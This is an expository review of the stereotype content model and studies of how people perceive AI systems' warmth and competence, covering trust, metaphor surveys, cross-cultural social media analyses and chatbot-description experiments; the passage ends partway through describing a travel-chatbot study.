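# Warmth and competence perceptions of AI and their effects on trust and hostility

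## What the stereotype content model says

According to several decades of social psychology, people judge one another chiefly by warmth and competence. Warmth is how well-intentioned someone seems toward the person judging them, and includes friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence is how able someone seems to carry out their intentions, and includes skill, intelligence and confidence. The psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed the stereotype content model in 2002 to explain prejudice among people. It holds that impressions of social groups vary mainly in warmth and competence, and that each combination evokes its own emotion. Researchers have since begun to apply the model to AI systems, which raises the question of how far its predictions about trust and hostility carry over from human groups to machines.

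### Two dimensions

This line of research starts with Asch (1946), *Forming Impressions of Personality*, in which students heard short lists of traits and were asked what sort of person they imagined. One group of 90 heard that somebody was intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Another group of 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". The students wrote a sketch of the person and then chose the traits that fitted from pairs of opposites. One student who heard "warm" imagined a scientist who perseveres through setbacks because he wants to do some good. One who heard "cold" described a snob, "calculating and unsympathetic". Choices about generosity, humor, popularity and shrewdness reversed between the two groups, while choices about reliability, seriousness, strength and honesty hardly changed. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*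 (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) later summarized the result as showing that an intelligent person seems wise if warm and sly if cold.

Asch did not think that warmth always mattered most. Swapping "polite" for "blunt" in the same list had a much weaker effect, as he expected, but "warm" itself also had less effect in other lists. When it appeared with "obedient", "weak" and "shallow", one student described it as "a dog-like affection". Most students who saw it with "shrewd" and "unscrupulous" thought the person was faking warmth to win others over.

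In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, a preregistered replication that shares Asch's title, Nauts and colleagues (2014) reran his key trait lists online with 1,023 participants. Participants again described the warm person clearly more positively than the cold one, and replacing "polite" with "blunt" made no difference. But when they ranked the traits by importance to their impression, 55.3% of those who saw the warm list put "intelligent" first and only 19.5% put "warm" first. With the cold list the gap was narrower, 36.2% against 30.0%. Asch's experiment is therefore good evidence that warmth affects how people see a capable person, but it is no evidence that warmth matters more than competence, although many textbooks cite it as proof of that.

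A fair amount of other research supports the priority of warmth. In research by the Polish psychologist Bogdan Wojciszke, which Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008) review in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, warmth accounted for 59% of the variation in people's overall impressions of others they knew well, and competence for 29%. Warmth determined whether an impression was good or bad, and competence determined how strong it was. In another experiment, people saw faces for a tenth of a second, and their snap judgments of trustworthiness matched unhurried judgments more closely than their snap judgments of competence did. The usual explanation is that people evolved to judge first whether a stranger means harm, because that is more urgent than knowing whether the stranger can do harm. Competence gains weight, however, when the judge depends on the other person's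 performance, as an employee depends on a boss.

Impressions of warmth and competence also change in response to different evidence. One mean or dishonest act can destroy a reputation for warmth, because observers read it as the person's true character. A kind act does little to change their view of someone they think is cold, since even bad people can be nice when it suits them. A reputation for competence survives a few blunders, as in the stock example of the absent-minded professor, but a single brilliant performance makes observers reconsider someone they thought was incompetent.

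The model's definition of "warmth" includes both friendliness and moral qualities such as honesty. Some psychologists argue that these are separate dimensions, and the question is unsettled. Asch's students thought the cold person was about as honest as the warm one, which gives some support to separating them.

### Where the impressions come from

According to the model, people infer a group's warmth and competence from its position in society. Competition lowers perceived warmth because, when one group gains at another's expense, members of the losing group conclude that their rivals wish them ill. Status raises perceived competence because observers assume that people with prestigious jobs, money and education must be capable. People make this second inference very regularly, although it is unreliable because status can also come from inheritance, connections or luck.

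The main evidence comes from surveys in which one sample lists the groups their society distinguishes and another rates those groups on a five-point scale for warmth, competence, status and competitiveness. The researchers ask respondents how society views each group, not how they view it themselves. This makes frank answers easier, but it also means that the surveys measure knowledge of a stereotype more than belief in it. In the American samples that Cuddy and colleagues report, the average correlation between status and competence was .81, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between competitiveness and warmth was much weaker, at −.29, but in the predicted direction. In surveys in 17 other nations, the correlations were .77 and −.17.

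Those figures measure how closely the ratings correlate within a single person's answers. Averaging people's answers for each group before calculating the correlation removes individual disagreement and makes the relationship look stronger. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* (2021), for instance, reports a correlation of −.77 between competition and warmth across groups. Within one person's answers, competition only weakly predicts warmth. Cuddy and colleagues suspect this is because their measure covered rivalry over money and power but left out conflicts over values.

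A correlation cannot show which judgment comes first, since people might dislike a group and only then decide that it is a rival. To test this, Peter Caprariello, Cuddy and Fiske invented an ethnic group and told students that it would soon immigrate to the United States. They varied whether the group's members held prestigious or lowly jobs at home, and whether they shared power and resources with other groups there or took them from those groups. Students then predicted how Americans would see the newcomers. High status raised only the competence ratings, while competition lowered only the warmth ratings. Cuddy and colleagues summarize the experiment but give no sample size.

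The same thing happens between individuals, even on little evidence. Ann Marie Russell and Fiske had pairs of students play a trivia game, either as a team or as rivals, and shuffled cards to make one the boss and the other the subordinate. Players judged rivals to be colder than teammates, and bosses to be more competent than subordinates. When asked, they denied that the game's set-up had influenced them and attributed their judgments to their partner's personality.

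In other studies, the effects of the two causes are less distinct. *Warmth and competence stereotypes about immigrant groups in Germany* (2019) found links in the expected directions, but the preregistered model fitted the data poorly. The fit improved when threat and status were each allowed to affect both warmth and competence. In *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* (2019), status was the best predictor of stereotypes, though its link to competence is weaker in Russia and other post-communist countries than elsewhere.

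### Four combinations and their emotions

Groups can be seen as high or low in warmth and high or low in competence, which gives four combinations. People admire groups that seem both warm and competent. In American surveys, these are the groups that most respondents belong to or want to join, such as the middle class, and their success does not harm the observer. People pity groups that seem warm but not competent, such as elderly and disabled people, whose misfortunes look undeserved and who do not compete with others for resources. People feel contempt for groups that seem neither warm nor competent, such as homeless people and welfare recipients, whom they blame for their position and regard as a burden on everyone else.

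The stereotype content model predicts that people will envy groups that seem competent but cold. American respondents put rich people, Asian people and Jewish people in this category. The observer accepts that the group is able and has something the observer lacks, but believes that it got there at others' expense. The resulting mixture of respect and resentment is called envious prejudice. The respect does not reduce the resentment, and may increase it, because competence makes an enemy more dangerous.

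Mixed stereotypes of this kind are the norm. Across the American samples, 83% of groups scored significantly higher on one dimension than on the other. Abroad the figure was 79%, and both mixed types (warm but incompetent, and competent but cold) appeared in 19 of 20 samples, the exception being a sample of Muslim Israelis. When Europeans rated the member states of the European Union, they rated no country high on both dimensions. They rated Germany and the United Kingdom the most competent and the least warm.

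American respondents also rated the emotions that each group arouses in society, and the pattern matched the theory in all four cases. The results for the invented immigrants were more mixed. As predicted, students expected the most admiration for high-status newcomers who did not compete, the most envy for high-status newcomers who did, and the most pity for low-status newcomers who did not. But low-status newcomers who competed, who should have drawn the most contempt, drew less than either high-status newcomers who competed or low-status newcomers who did not. Cuddy and colleagues offer a plausible but after-the-fact explanation, suggesting that students were unwilling to report contempt for anyone, since most of their answers were near the middle of the scale.

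Later work complicates the prediction for envy as well. *Social–Structural Antecedents Come Forward to Elicit Envy to Distant Out-Groups* (2021) found that the effect of competence on envy depended on warmth, and vice versa. Perceived group strength also predicted envy, but the proxy for competition did not. That proxy measured fear of assimilation, a cultural threat, rather than rivalry over resources, so the result does not rule out the original account.

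### From emotion to behavior

The BIAS map ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes") extends the model to predict behavior. It sorts behavior by whether it helps or harms a group and by how much deliberate effort it takes. Active facilitation means helping or protecting a group, and active harm means attacking or obstructing it. Passive facilitation means going along with a group because that is useful, so any benefit to the group is a by-product. Passive harm means neglecting or excluding a group.

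Warmth governs the active behaviors, on the theory that a friend or an enemy calls for a response. Competence governs the passive ones, because able people have something to offer and are worth associating with, while people can safely ignore those who seem to have nothing to offer.

| Impression | Position in society | Emotion | Predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | High status, no competition | Admiration | Active and passive facilitation |
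| Warm, not competent | Low status, no competition | Pity | Active facilitation, passive harm |
| Competent, not warm | High status, competition | Envy | Passive facilitation, active harm |
| Neither | Low status, competition | Contempt | Active and passive harm |

The model predicts that people will both cooperate with envied groups and harm them, but at different times. Fiske and colleagues give the example of a neighborhood where outsiders own the shops. In ordinary years the neighbors buy there because the shops are good, even if they don't like the owners. When public order collapses, the same neighbors may loot the shops, as happened to Korean shopkeepers in the Los Angeles riots. The neighbors see the owners as competent but not warm, so they have no reason to keep cooperating once it no longer benefits them.

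Glick has proposed an explanation for why envy is more likely to turn violent in hard times. People who suffer a shared misfortune, such as an economic collapse, look for someone who caused it. They find it plausible to blame a group that seems both powerful and ill-intentioned, whereas a weak group would not seem capable of wrecking an economy. Nazi propaganda exaggerated the power of Jews, and propaganda before the Rwandan genocide made similar claims about the Tutsi, a high-status minority. These cases fit the theory well, but Glick selected them, so they cannot show how often envy leads to violence.

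Survey evidence supports the cooperative half of the prediction better than the hostile half. In a representative telephone survey of 571 American adults, each respondent rated four of twenty groups and said how Americans treat them. As the map predicts, competence correlated with passive facilitation (.64) and warmth with active facilitation (.47). But warmth correlated at least as strongly with passive facilitation (.53), so the two kinds of help do not divide between warmth and competence as clearly as the map suggests. Envy correlated with passive facilitation at .43 but with active harm at only .21, while contempt correlated with active harm at .54. When the researchers compared averages for whole groups, the correlation between envy and active harm was no longer statistically significant.

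In a follow-up study, Cuddy and colleagues also measured anger and found that it accounted for the entire link between envy and active harm. This suggests that envy leads to active harm mainly when something turns it into anger.

Experiments give the hostile half somewhat more support. In one, researchers told students which emotion an invented immigrant group usually arouses. The students expected more active harm toward an envied group than toward an admired or pitied one, although envy and pity had smaller effects than admiration and contempt. In another experiment, participants imagined sharing a course project with a classmate. They were more willing to take the partner's ideas seriously if the partner was competent, and more willing to claim undue credit for the partner's work if the partner was cold.

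All of this concerns what people say they or others would do. A study of prejudice against Asian Americans by Monica Lin and colleagues comes closer to actual behavior because it included a real encounter. The belief that Asian Americans are unsociable drove rejection there, rather than the belief that they are too competent. If that holds more widely, perceived coldness causes most of the rejection and perceived competence causes little by itself.

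### Why envy is hard to measure

The evidence may be weak partly because people are reluctant to admit envy, even on behalf of their group, since doing so means admitting that somebody else has done better. They tend to present it as indignation at an unfair advantage. Questionnaire items about envy will therefore miss some of it, and items about anger or resentment will record some envy as those emotions.

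The standard scales can count envy as contempt. They measure envy with the words "envious" and "jealous", but list "resentful" among the items for contempt. A respondent who resents a successful rival but will not call it envy therefore raises that rival's contempt score. This might help explain why rich competitors drew more contempt than poor ones in the immigrant experiment, though nobody seems to have tested it.

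Asking people what "society" feels avoids some of the embarrassment, and brain imaging avoids more of it. Pictures of rich people and professionals produced more activity than pictures of other groups in the amygdala, a region involved in vigilance. They also engaged an area that people use when thinking about other minds. This vigilance is consistent with envy, but also with fear of powerful people or curiosity about them, and Cuddy and colleagues accept that imaging alone cannot identify the emotion.

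### Trust and reliance

Perceived warmth, trust and reliance are separate, though they are easy to confuse because the model counts trustworthiness as part of warmth. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's goals when one cannot fully check it. It depends on beliefs about both intent and ability, so it involves competence as well as warmth. Reliance is a behavior, acting on the system's advice or output.

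Trust and reliance often don't match. A driver may doubt a navigation app but still follow it through a strange city because nothing better is available, while another may trust the app completely but leave it off on the familiar drive home. A questionnaire that measures trust therefore may not reveal much about reliance, and behavioral records can show that people relied on a system but not why.

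Neither high nor low trust is good in itself. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Someone who accepts a program's translation of a menu, but asks a lawyer to check its translation of a contract, has calibrated trust if the program translates menus well and contracts poorly.

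## How people rate AI systems, and what moves the ratings

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, tested the stereotype content model on machines in nine studies with 3,300 participants in the United States. They found that people describe AI systems in terms of warmth and competence, and usually think them more competent than warm. Susan Fiske helped create the model, and Kevin McKee worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory that paid for the research. Most of the systems in the studies predate today's chatbots, and later research has produced more mixed results.

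### Software as a social actor

The model describes judgments about intent, so it applies to AI only if people think of AI systems as having intentions. Three small studies, with 30 participants each, compared a virtual assistant, a recommender system and a game-playing program with everyday tools that do similar jobs. In the first, participants credited the AI systems with more intentions and goals, and more of "a mind of its own", than the tools. In the second, participants imagined using each one. They expected to feel no more grateful to the AI systems than to the tools, but thought they would be slightly more likely to thank the AI systems. In the third, participants found it more appropriate when somebody else thanked an AI system than when they thanked a tool.

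People can think a program has more of a mind than an everyday tool and still think it has very little, so the comparison with tools doesn't show much. When people thank a machine without feeling grateful, they also seem to be following a habit from conversation more than expressing a belief that the machine meant well. McKee and colleagues conclude that people see AI systems as social actors. That is fair if it means that people extend some social habits to these systems, but the three studies don't show that people think a recommender system wishes them well or ill.

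### More competent than warm

The researchers tested whether warmth and competence come up without prompting by asking 99 people to write a few sentences about each of 14 systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Apple's assistant Siri, Netflix's film recommendations, self-driving cars and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Software counted the words related to each dimension. On average, 9.4% of the content concerned warmth and 10.7% concerned competence. The components of these two dimensions took up more space than most other topics people raise when describing someone. Another 113 people wrote about AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition, with similar results (8.5% and 11.5%). One participant called a system "fair and impartial" and another called one "impersonal and cold".

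McKee and colleagues found that people said somewhat more about competence than warmth when describing AI systems, the reverse of the usual pattern for human groups. They do not settle on a reason. One possibility is that people depend on software to do something for them, and competence also matters more between people when one depends on the other in this way.

In the sixth study, 154 people rated 15 systems on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The warmth score averaged their answers for "warm" and "well-intentioned", and the competence score averaged "competent" and "intelligent". As in the surveys of human groups, the questions asked how most Americans see each system. Competence came out well ahead of warmth, by 0.72 standard deviations, which is a fairly large difference by the standards of psychology. The ratings also depended on the system's role:

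| Role | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Game players | 2.66 | 3.65 |
| Virtual assistants | 3.11 | 3.68 |
| Recommender systems | 2.70 | 3.27 |

People saw assistants as about as competent as game-playing programs, but warmer. They saw recommender systems as less competent than either, and hardly warmer than the game-playing programs. Recommender systems still attracted the most words about warmth in the written impressions, but the software counted both "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" as warmth content. People may have written a lot about the motives of recommender systems because they had doubts about them.

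Role explained only about 4% of the variation in each rating. The roles also differ in many ways besides whose interests they serve, so these averages cannot explain why assistants seem warmer. The researchers therefore examined the causes proposed in the model.

### Shared interests and independent action

According to the model, perceived warmth depends on covariation of interests, meaning how far a good outcome for the other party is also good for oneself, and perceived competence depends on status. McKee and colleagues proposed autonomy as a second source of perceived competence, reasoning that a program that only responds to commands may look like a device rather than an agent.

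The participants who rated the 15 systems also judged them on these qualities, and all three predictions held. Perceived covariation of interests was associated with warmth (regression coefficient 0.42), and perceived autonomy with competence (0.25). Status was only weakly associated with competence (0.11), although it is the model's most dependable predictor in surveys of human groups. This may be because nobody has settled what status means for a program. The questionnaire asked whether each system was "expensive" and "high-status", and a free chess program would score low on "expensive" even if it beat every grandmaster.

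Two experiments then tested whether autonomy and covariation of interests affect the ratings. In one, 901 people read a short description of an invented system called Rho, which played games, recommended things or acted as an assistant. Some read that its designers had made it find helping people rewarding, others read that it found something else rewarding, and a third group read nothing about its rewards. For instance, the game-playing Rho was either "designed to find it rewarding to help a partner win games" or designed to enjoy winning against its opponents.

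The description of the rewards changed perceived covariation of interests only from 3.15 to 3.31 on the five-point scale, and explained about 1% of the variation in the answers. People who saw more shared interest also rated Rho as warmer. McKee and colleagues estimated that helpful rewards raised warmth by 0.09 points through perceived interests (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.18).

That is a very small effect, and only the first step relies on random assignment. Participants rated Rho's warmth and its interests on the same questionnaire, so the second step is a correlation, and some people may have decided that Rho was nice and then inferred that it was on their side. The wording may also have hidden part of the effect. The study measured covariation of interests by asking whether Rho was "good for society", which is not the same as being good for the person answering. For example, a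 program trying to beat someone at chess works against that person's interests without harming society.

The autonomy experiment had the same design, with 903 participants, and produced a clearer result. Some participants read that Rho could "take action without needing to be prompted", and others read that it would wait for a prompt. Perceived autonomy was 3.42 in the first group and 2.80 in the second. Participants who perceived more autonomy also tended to rate Rho as more competent. The estimated effect of the description on competence through perceived autonomy was 0.23 points, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.31. The objection about the second step also applies here.

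### A game played for money

Descriptions of imaginary systems give people little reason to care whose side the system is on. In the ninth study, 1,040 people played a game for money against AI agents that the researchers had trained. At the start of each round, the participant and the agent each received ten tokens and chose how many to give to the other. Each token multiplied by five on the way, so a player's payoff for the round was:

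payoff = 10 − tokens given + 5 × tokens received

Each player ended with 50 tokens if both gave everything and 10 if both kept everything. If one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the giver ended with 0 and the other with 60. In a single round, a player always earns more by keeping every token, but both earn more if both give than if both keep, so the game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants played two rounds with the same agent and earned one cent per token, so full cooperation in both rounds would earn a participant one dollar.

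The researchers varied two things. The first was how far the agent's rewards matched the participant's. They trained three neural networks on the same game, each with a different target for how the gains should divide between itself and its partner. They expressed the division as an angle, the arctangent of the partner's return divided by the agent's own:

training reward = own return − w × |target angle − arctan(partner's return ÷ own return)|

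The constant w sets how much a departure from the target counts. An agent with a target of 0° did best in training when its partner got nothing, so it learned to share little. An agent with a target of 45° did best when the two returns were equal, so it learned to share a moderate amount. An agent with a target of 90° did best when nearly everything went to its partner, so it learned to share a lot.

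The second factor was the agent's autonomy. Some participants had to click a button before the agent would make its choice, while for others it began on its own. The button did not affect how well the agent played.

Participants read a description of their agent and answered questions to show they understood it. They then made their first choice and rated the agent before learning what it had done. The average warmth score was 3.08 for the generous agent, 2.80 for the moderate one and 2.26 for the selfish one. This effect is far bigger than the one in the study of written descriptions, and it comes from comparing warmth directly between randomly assigned groups, so it is the best evidence that alignment of interests causes perceived warmth. After participants had seen the agents play, the effect grew. The agent's type explained 9% of the variation in warmth after the first choice and 31%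 at the end.

Agents that acted by themselves scored 3.68 for competence, compared with 3.36 for agents that needed a click. The difference persisted after two rounds, but by then it explained only about 1% of the variation. It shows that people will rate a machine as more competent because of something unrelated to its ability. Across all conditions, agents again seemed more competent than warm, by 0.57 standard deviations. These participants gave their own opinions, so the gap in the earlier survey did not arise only because it asked what most Americans think.

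Participants who rated their agent as warmer had also given it more tokens in the first round (odds ratio 1.16), while competence ratings had no detectable association with giving (1.02). For example, someone who would otherwise give five of the ten tokens would give about 5.4 if they rated the agent one unit warmer. In the second round, the odds ratio for warmth rose to 1.39, or about 5.8 tokens in the same example, and competence had a weak association as well (1.13).

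McKee and colleagues say that warmth "predicted" giving, but participants made each choice before giving the corresponding rating. Someone who had just handed over eight tokens had a motive to think well of the recipient. By the second rating, participants had also seen how the agent treated them, and they would have both rated a generous agent as warmer and given it more in return. The comments participants wrote afterward do fit the idea that warmth mattered more. Those who mentioned trust tended to refer to the agent's manner toward them, as in "seems cold and not like a team player". Still, the study measured how people treated an agent that the researchers had assigned to them, not which agent they would have picked.

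### Warmer metaphors since ChatGPT

McKee and colleagues mostly asked about narrow systems, such as chess programs and film recommenders. Since then, many people have come to know AI mainly as something they talk to. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) tracked this change by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". They surveyed about 1,000 new people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, matched each sample to the national population, and collected 11,790 usable answers.

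People most often compared AI to a tool (such as a calculator), a brain, a search engine, an assistant or a robot, but none of these made up more than about a tenth of the answers. Others compared it to a child, a genie, a dog in training or a fairy godmother, and only 57 people compared it to a thief.

Over the period, people compared AI to a friend or a teacher more often, and to a computer or a search engine less often. The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. The average warmth score rose by 41%, while the average competence score fell by 8%.

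The last figure is surprising, because AI systems became much more capable in those months. It probably reflects a change in what people compared AI to rather than a lower opinion of its abilities. "Computer", "search engine" and "synthesizer" were among the four types of metaphor with the highest competence scores, and all three became less common. Someone who stops calling AI a computer and starts calling it an assistant lowers the average even if they now think it can do more.

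The scores should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers used a language model that turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. They did the same for thousands of words that psychologists associate with warmth or coldness, and scored each metaphor by whether it was closer to the warm words or the cold ones. This method can score thousands of answers, but it handles tone poorly. It classified "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm, and "a forever friend" as cold and incompetent. Such errors matter less for a trend than for a single answer, as long as they are about equally frequent each month. The percentage changes also depend on the starting score, because the scale runs from −1 to 1 and a small rise from a score near zero is a large percentage increase.

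Cheng and colleagues found that nearly all types of metaphor for AI were both warm and competent on average, with "thief" the exception on warmth. This does not contradict the finding that AI seems more competent than warm, because the warmth and competence scores come from different sets of words and a score of 0.1 on one can't be assumed to equal 0.1 on the other. The metaphors are evidence that Americans have started to use warmer comparisons when they describe AI in general.

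Ratings also differ between groups of people. Men's metaphors portrayed AI as warmer and more competent, but less human-like, than those of women and non-binary people did. People of color portrayed it as warmer, more competent and more human-like than white participants did, and older people portrayed it as more human-like but less competent than younger people did. Across all the metaphors, human-likeness and warmth were only weakly correlated (0.17), so people who describe AI as human-like don't necessarily see it as warm.

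### The United States and China

Much of this research covers only Americans. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the United States with China by analyzing about 950,000 posts on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart, Weibo. The posts date from July 2017 to January 2023 and discuss chatbots and voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa, the companion app Replika and Microsoft's Chinese companion XiaoIce.

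Of the American posts about these products, 44% concerned practical tasks such as setting an alarm, and 4% concerned social exchanges such as joking or flirting. Of the Chinese posts, 11% concerned tasks and 17% concerned social exchanges, even though many of these posts involved assistants that companies had designed for practical use. Liu and colleagues suggest that Chinese users draw on an East Asian tradition in which objects can have a spirit, but they did not test this, and the difference might equally come from what people use each platform for.

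To measure warmth and competence, the researchers trained a program on the posts and checked whether the names of the products appeared in contexts similar to those of warm or cold words, and of competent or incompetent ones. Positive scores mean warm or competent:

| | US warmth | US competence | China warmth | China competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversational agents | 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
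| Practical assistants | −0.19 | −0.68 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Virtual companions | 0.29 | −1.15 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The first row suggests that Americans think more highly of conversational agents than Chinese people do, on both warmth and competence, but the other rows suggest the opposite. The American competence score is strongly positive overall but negative for practical assistants and for companions. It is also negative when Liu and colleagues divide the same products by whether they speak or have a physical body. An average cannot normally be higher than all its parts, so the overall score may draw on general words such as "chatbot" as well as product names. Whatever the reason, the result depends too heavily on the method to support a ranking of the two countries.

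The "virtual companions" category covers only one product in each country, Replika in the American data and XiaoIce in the Chinese data. Chinese users see companions as competent and Americans don't, but this difference may reflect the products rather than the cultures. In both countries, companions score higher on warmth than assistants do, which fits the American ratings in which a system's role affected its perceived warmth.

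### Whether the two ratings are independent

The stereotype content model treats warmth and competence as separate dimensions, and McKee and colleagues found a separate cause for each. Liu and colleagues report no significant correlation between warmth and competence, but they calculated it from six overlapping product categories, and the confidence interval (−0.72 to 0.88) is compatible with almost any relationship. Experiments that change one impression and measure the other provide better evidence.

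In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran a series of such experiments, all preregistered, with about 3,900 participants. They measured morality, which they defined to include caring about others and avoiding harm to them. This covers the part of warmth that concerns good intentions but leaves out friendliness.

In one experiment, 695 British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. They learned that experts had judged Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and then guessed the other trait. For both Tom and OmegaAI, participants expected the intelligent version to be more moral than the unintelligent one, and the moral version to be more intelligent than the immoral one. They thought the immoral Tom was especially unintelligent, more so than the immoral OmegaAI.

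In a second experiment, 739 people rated Tom or OmegaAI as low in one trait, then read that a breakthrough had raised that trait dramatically. The breakthrough was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. Becoming superintelligent raised perceived morality by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale for Tom and about 1.1 for OmegaAI. A gain in morality raised perceived intelligence by about 0.6 points for Tom and 1.0 for OmegaAI. So participants inferred intelligence from morality more strongly than the reverse when judging Tom, but about equally in both directions when judging OmegaAI.

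To check whether earlier participants had only meant that a smarter machine would understand moral rules better, Myers and Everett told new participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and treat them fairly. Higher intelligence raised ratings of moral competence the most, by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. But it also raised ratings of moral motivation, by about 0.8 points for Tom and roughly twice as much for OmegaAI. People therefore expect a more intelligent machine to have better intentions, even when told that intelligence means only the ability to achieve goals.

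Inferring good intentions from intelligence conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the view of Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The thesis allows intelligence and good behavior to go together in practice, and Myers and Everett accept that more capable models today tend to match human moral judgments more closely. They attribute this to developers' safety training efforts. If this explanation is correct, people who make the inference are roughly right about today's products, but for the wrong reason, and would misjudge a capable model whose developer had skipped the training.

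In two experiments that compared separate groups, participants rated the intelligent OmegaAI as no less dangerous than the unintelligent one. In one experiment where participants rated OmegaAI before and after it became more intelligent, perceived danger fell slightly, but similar gains had raised it in earlier pilot studies. Greater intelligence may lower perceived danger by suggesting better intentions, but also raise it by suggesting a greater capacity to do damage if the intentions are bad.

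These experiments show that when an AI seems more competent, people also think better of its intentions. Psychologists call this a halo effect and have long studied it in judgments of people. It is consistent with the finding that AI seems more competent than warm, since both ratings can rise together while competence stays ahead. But if competence alone improves perceived intentions, something else must make a highly competent machine seem cold. In the stereotype content model, that factor is competition, and the stories about OmegaAI gave participants no reason to think its gain would be their loss. None of these studies made a machine both more intelligent and opposed to the participant's interests, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

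Some design features move ratings of warmth and competence in the same direction, while others raise one and lower the other. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people who thought a chatbot had tailored its answers to them also tended to see it as warm and competent. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) cites evidence that people often see systems with a female persona as warmer but less competent than those with a male one. Warmth and competence are therefore distinct enough to need separate questions, but a designer who changes one should expect the other to change too.

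### What the scales measure in a machine

Psychologists wrote these rating scales for people, and the same words may not mean the same thing when applied to a program. There is some reason to doubt the warmth scale in particular. When participants rated the 15 real systems, the two-item warmth scale had a reliability of 0.63, which implies that ratings of "warm" and "well-intentioned" correlated at only about 0.46. The competence scale, which used "competent" and "intelligent", had a reliability of 0.81, which implies a correlation of about 0.68. So people who thought a system was well-intentioned often did not think it was warm, or the reverse. This could happen with a device such as a smoke alarm, which exists entirely for its owner's benefit but does not seem warm.

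In the game played for money, the reliability of the warmth scale rose to 0.80. Participants were dealing with an agent that could give them money or keep it, and they seem to have treated the two words as a single judgment about whether the agent was on their side. This comparison is only suggestive because it is between studies that used different systems. But it would make sense if a machine's warmth had a clear meaning mainly when the machine has some choice about how to treat the person rating it.

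A low warmth score is also ambiguous. The scale runs from "not at all" warm to "extremely" warm, with no point for hostile or ill-intentioned. People who rate a person as not at all warm usually mean that the person is unkind, but they may give a chess program the same rating only because it has no feelings. Several of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected describe AI this way, as a robot that processes information but feels nothing, or a brain that works without emotions. The model's predictions about coldness depend on people thinking that the other party wishes them ill, so those predictions may not apply to an AI that people see only as unfeeling.

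Some research suggests that people have this second meaning in mind. Tsourgianni and Harris (2023), in *AI Perception*, set out to test two theories on systems ranging from drones to programs that write poems. One was the stereotype content model, and the other holds that people judge minds by agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). *Mapping AI Perception*, a later preregistered study with 123 participants, compared the same theories and found that different AI systems fell into distinct clusters, so people do not hold a single stereotype of AI. The clusters differed mainly in competence and in what the researchers call subjectivity, meaning how well a system seems to simulate having experiences of its own.

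Subjectivity differs from warmth, since a system that convincingly simulated spite could seem to have an inner life without seeming warm. Competence in this study also refers to how well an AI performs its intended functions, rather than how well it carries out its own intentions. People may therefore judge a machine by whether it works and seems to have an inner life, instead of by whether it is able and friendly, as they judge other people. One study of 123 people cannot establish that, and the results from the money game suggest otherwise, because the agent's generosity strongly affected warmth ratings. Both could be true if people consider a machine's intentions only when they have something at stake.

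### The system, the category or the company

Even when people understand the scale as intended, they may be rating different things. The 15 systems in McKee and colleagues' study included well-known products, and Fiske and others have found in separate research that people also judge brands by warmth and competence. A rating of Siri could therefore include an opinion of Apple. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that a system's status might come from its developers, and that people may feel warmer toward a system if they share its developers' values, but they did not test either idea.

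In the metaphor study, people gave their views on AI in general, but some answered about the industry. One described a fad that would mostly benefit "companies that already make too much money". Those who called AI a thief were complaining about the use of other people's writing and art, which is a decision developers make. The program that analyzed the Twitter and Weibo posts could not separate views of AI from views of the industry either. It learned what "Siri" means from every post containing the name, including posts about a lawsuit accusing Apple of breaching users' privacy.

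The invented systems avoid this problem. Participants who read about Rho or played against it had no brand to go on, and its rewards and autonomy still affected their ratings, so people can form an impression of a system without an impression of its maker. These studies don't show how much a known maker affects ratings, because none of them compared ratings of the same system under different company names. Until a study does, a low warmth score for a commercial product could mean that people distrust its behavior, or that they like the product but distrust the company that sells it.

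## How descriptions, voices and conversational style change the impression

A company can change how warm or competent an AI system seems without changing what it can do. It can describe the product differently, give it a face or a voice, or instruct it to speak in a friendlier tone. In experiments, tone reliably changes perceived warmth. A description changes what people expect, but a short conversation can erase or even reverse that effect. Researchers know much less about the effects of apparent age, gender and voice.

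### The description people read before use

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told people that a travel-booking chatbot was "modeled after" a certain kind of person. They used earlier ratings from a separate group to choose one description for each combination of warmth and competence in the stereotype content model. The "trained professional travel assistant" seemed warm and competent, the "shrewd travel executive" competent but not warm, the "toddler" warm but not competent, and the "inexperienced teenager" neither. A fifth group read no description.

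Participants then used a text chat to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, choosing a hotel and two flights. The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, whom the researchers had hired and trained to answer in a neutral tone from a fixed database. The workers did not know which description each participant had read, so every group received much the same service. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140 for the analysis.

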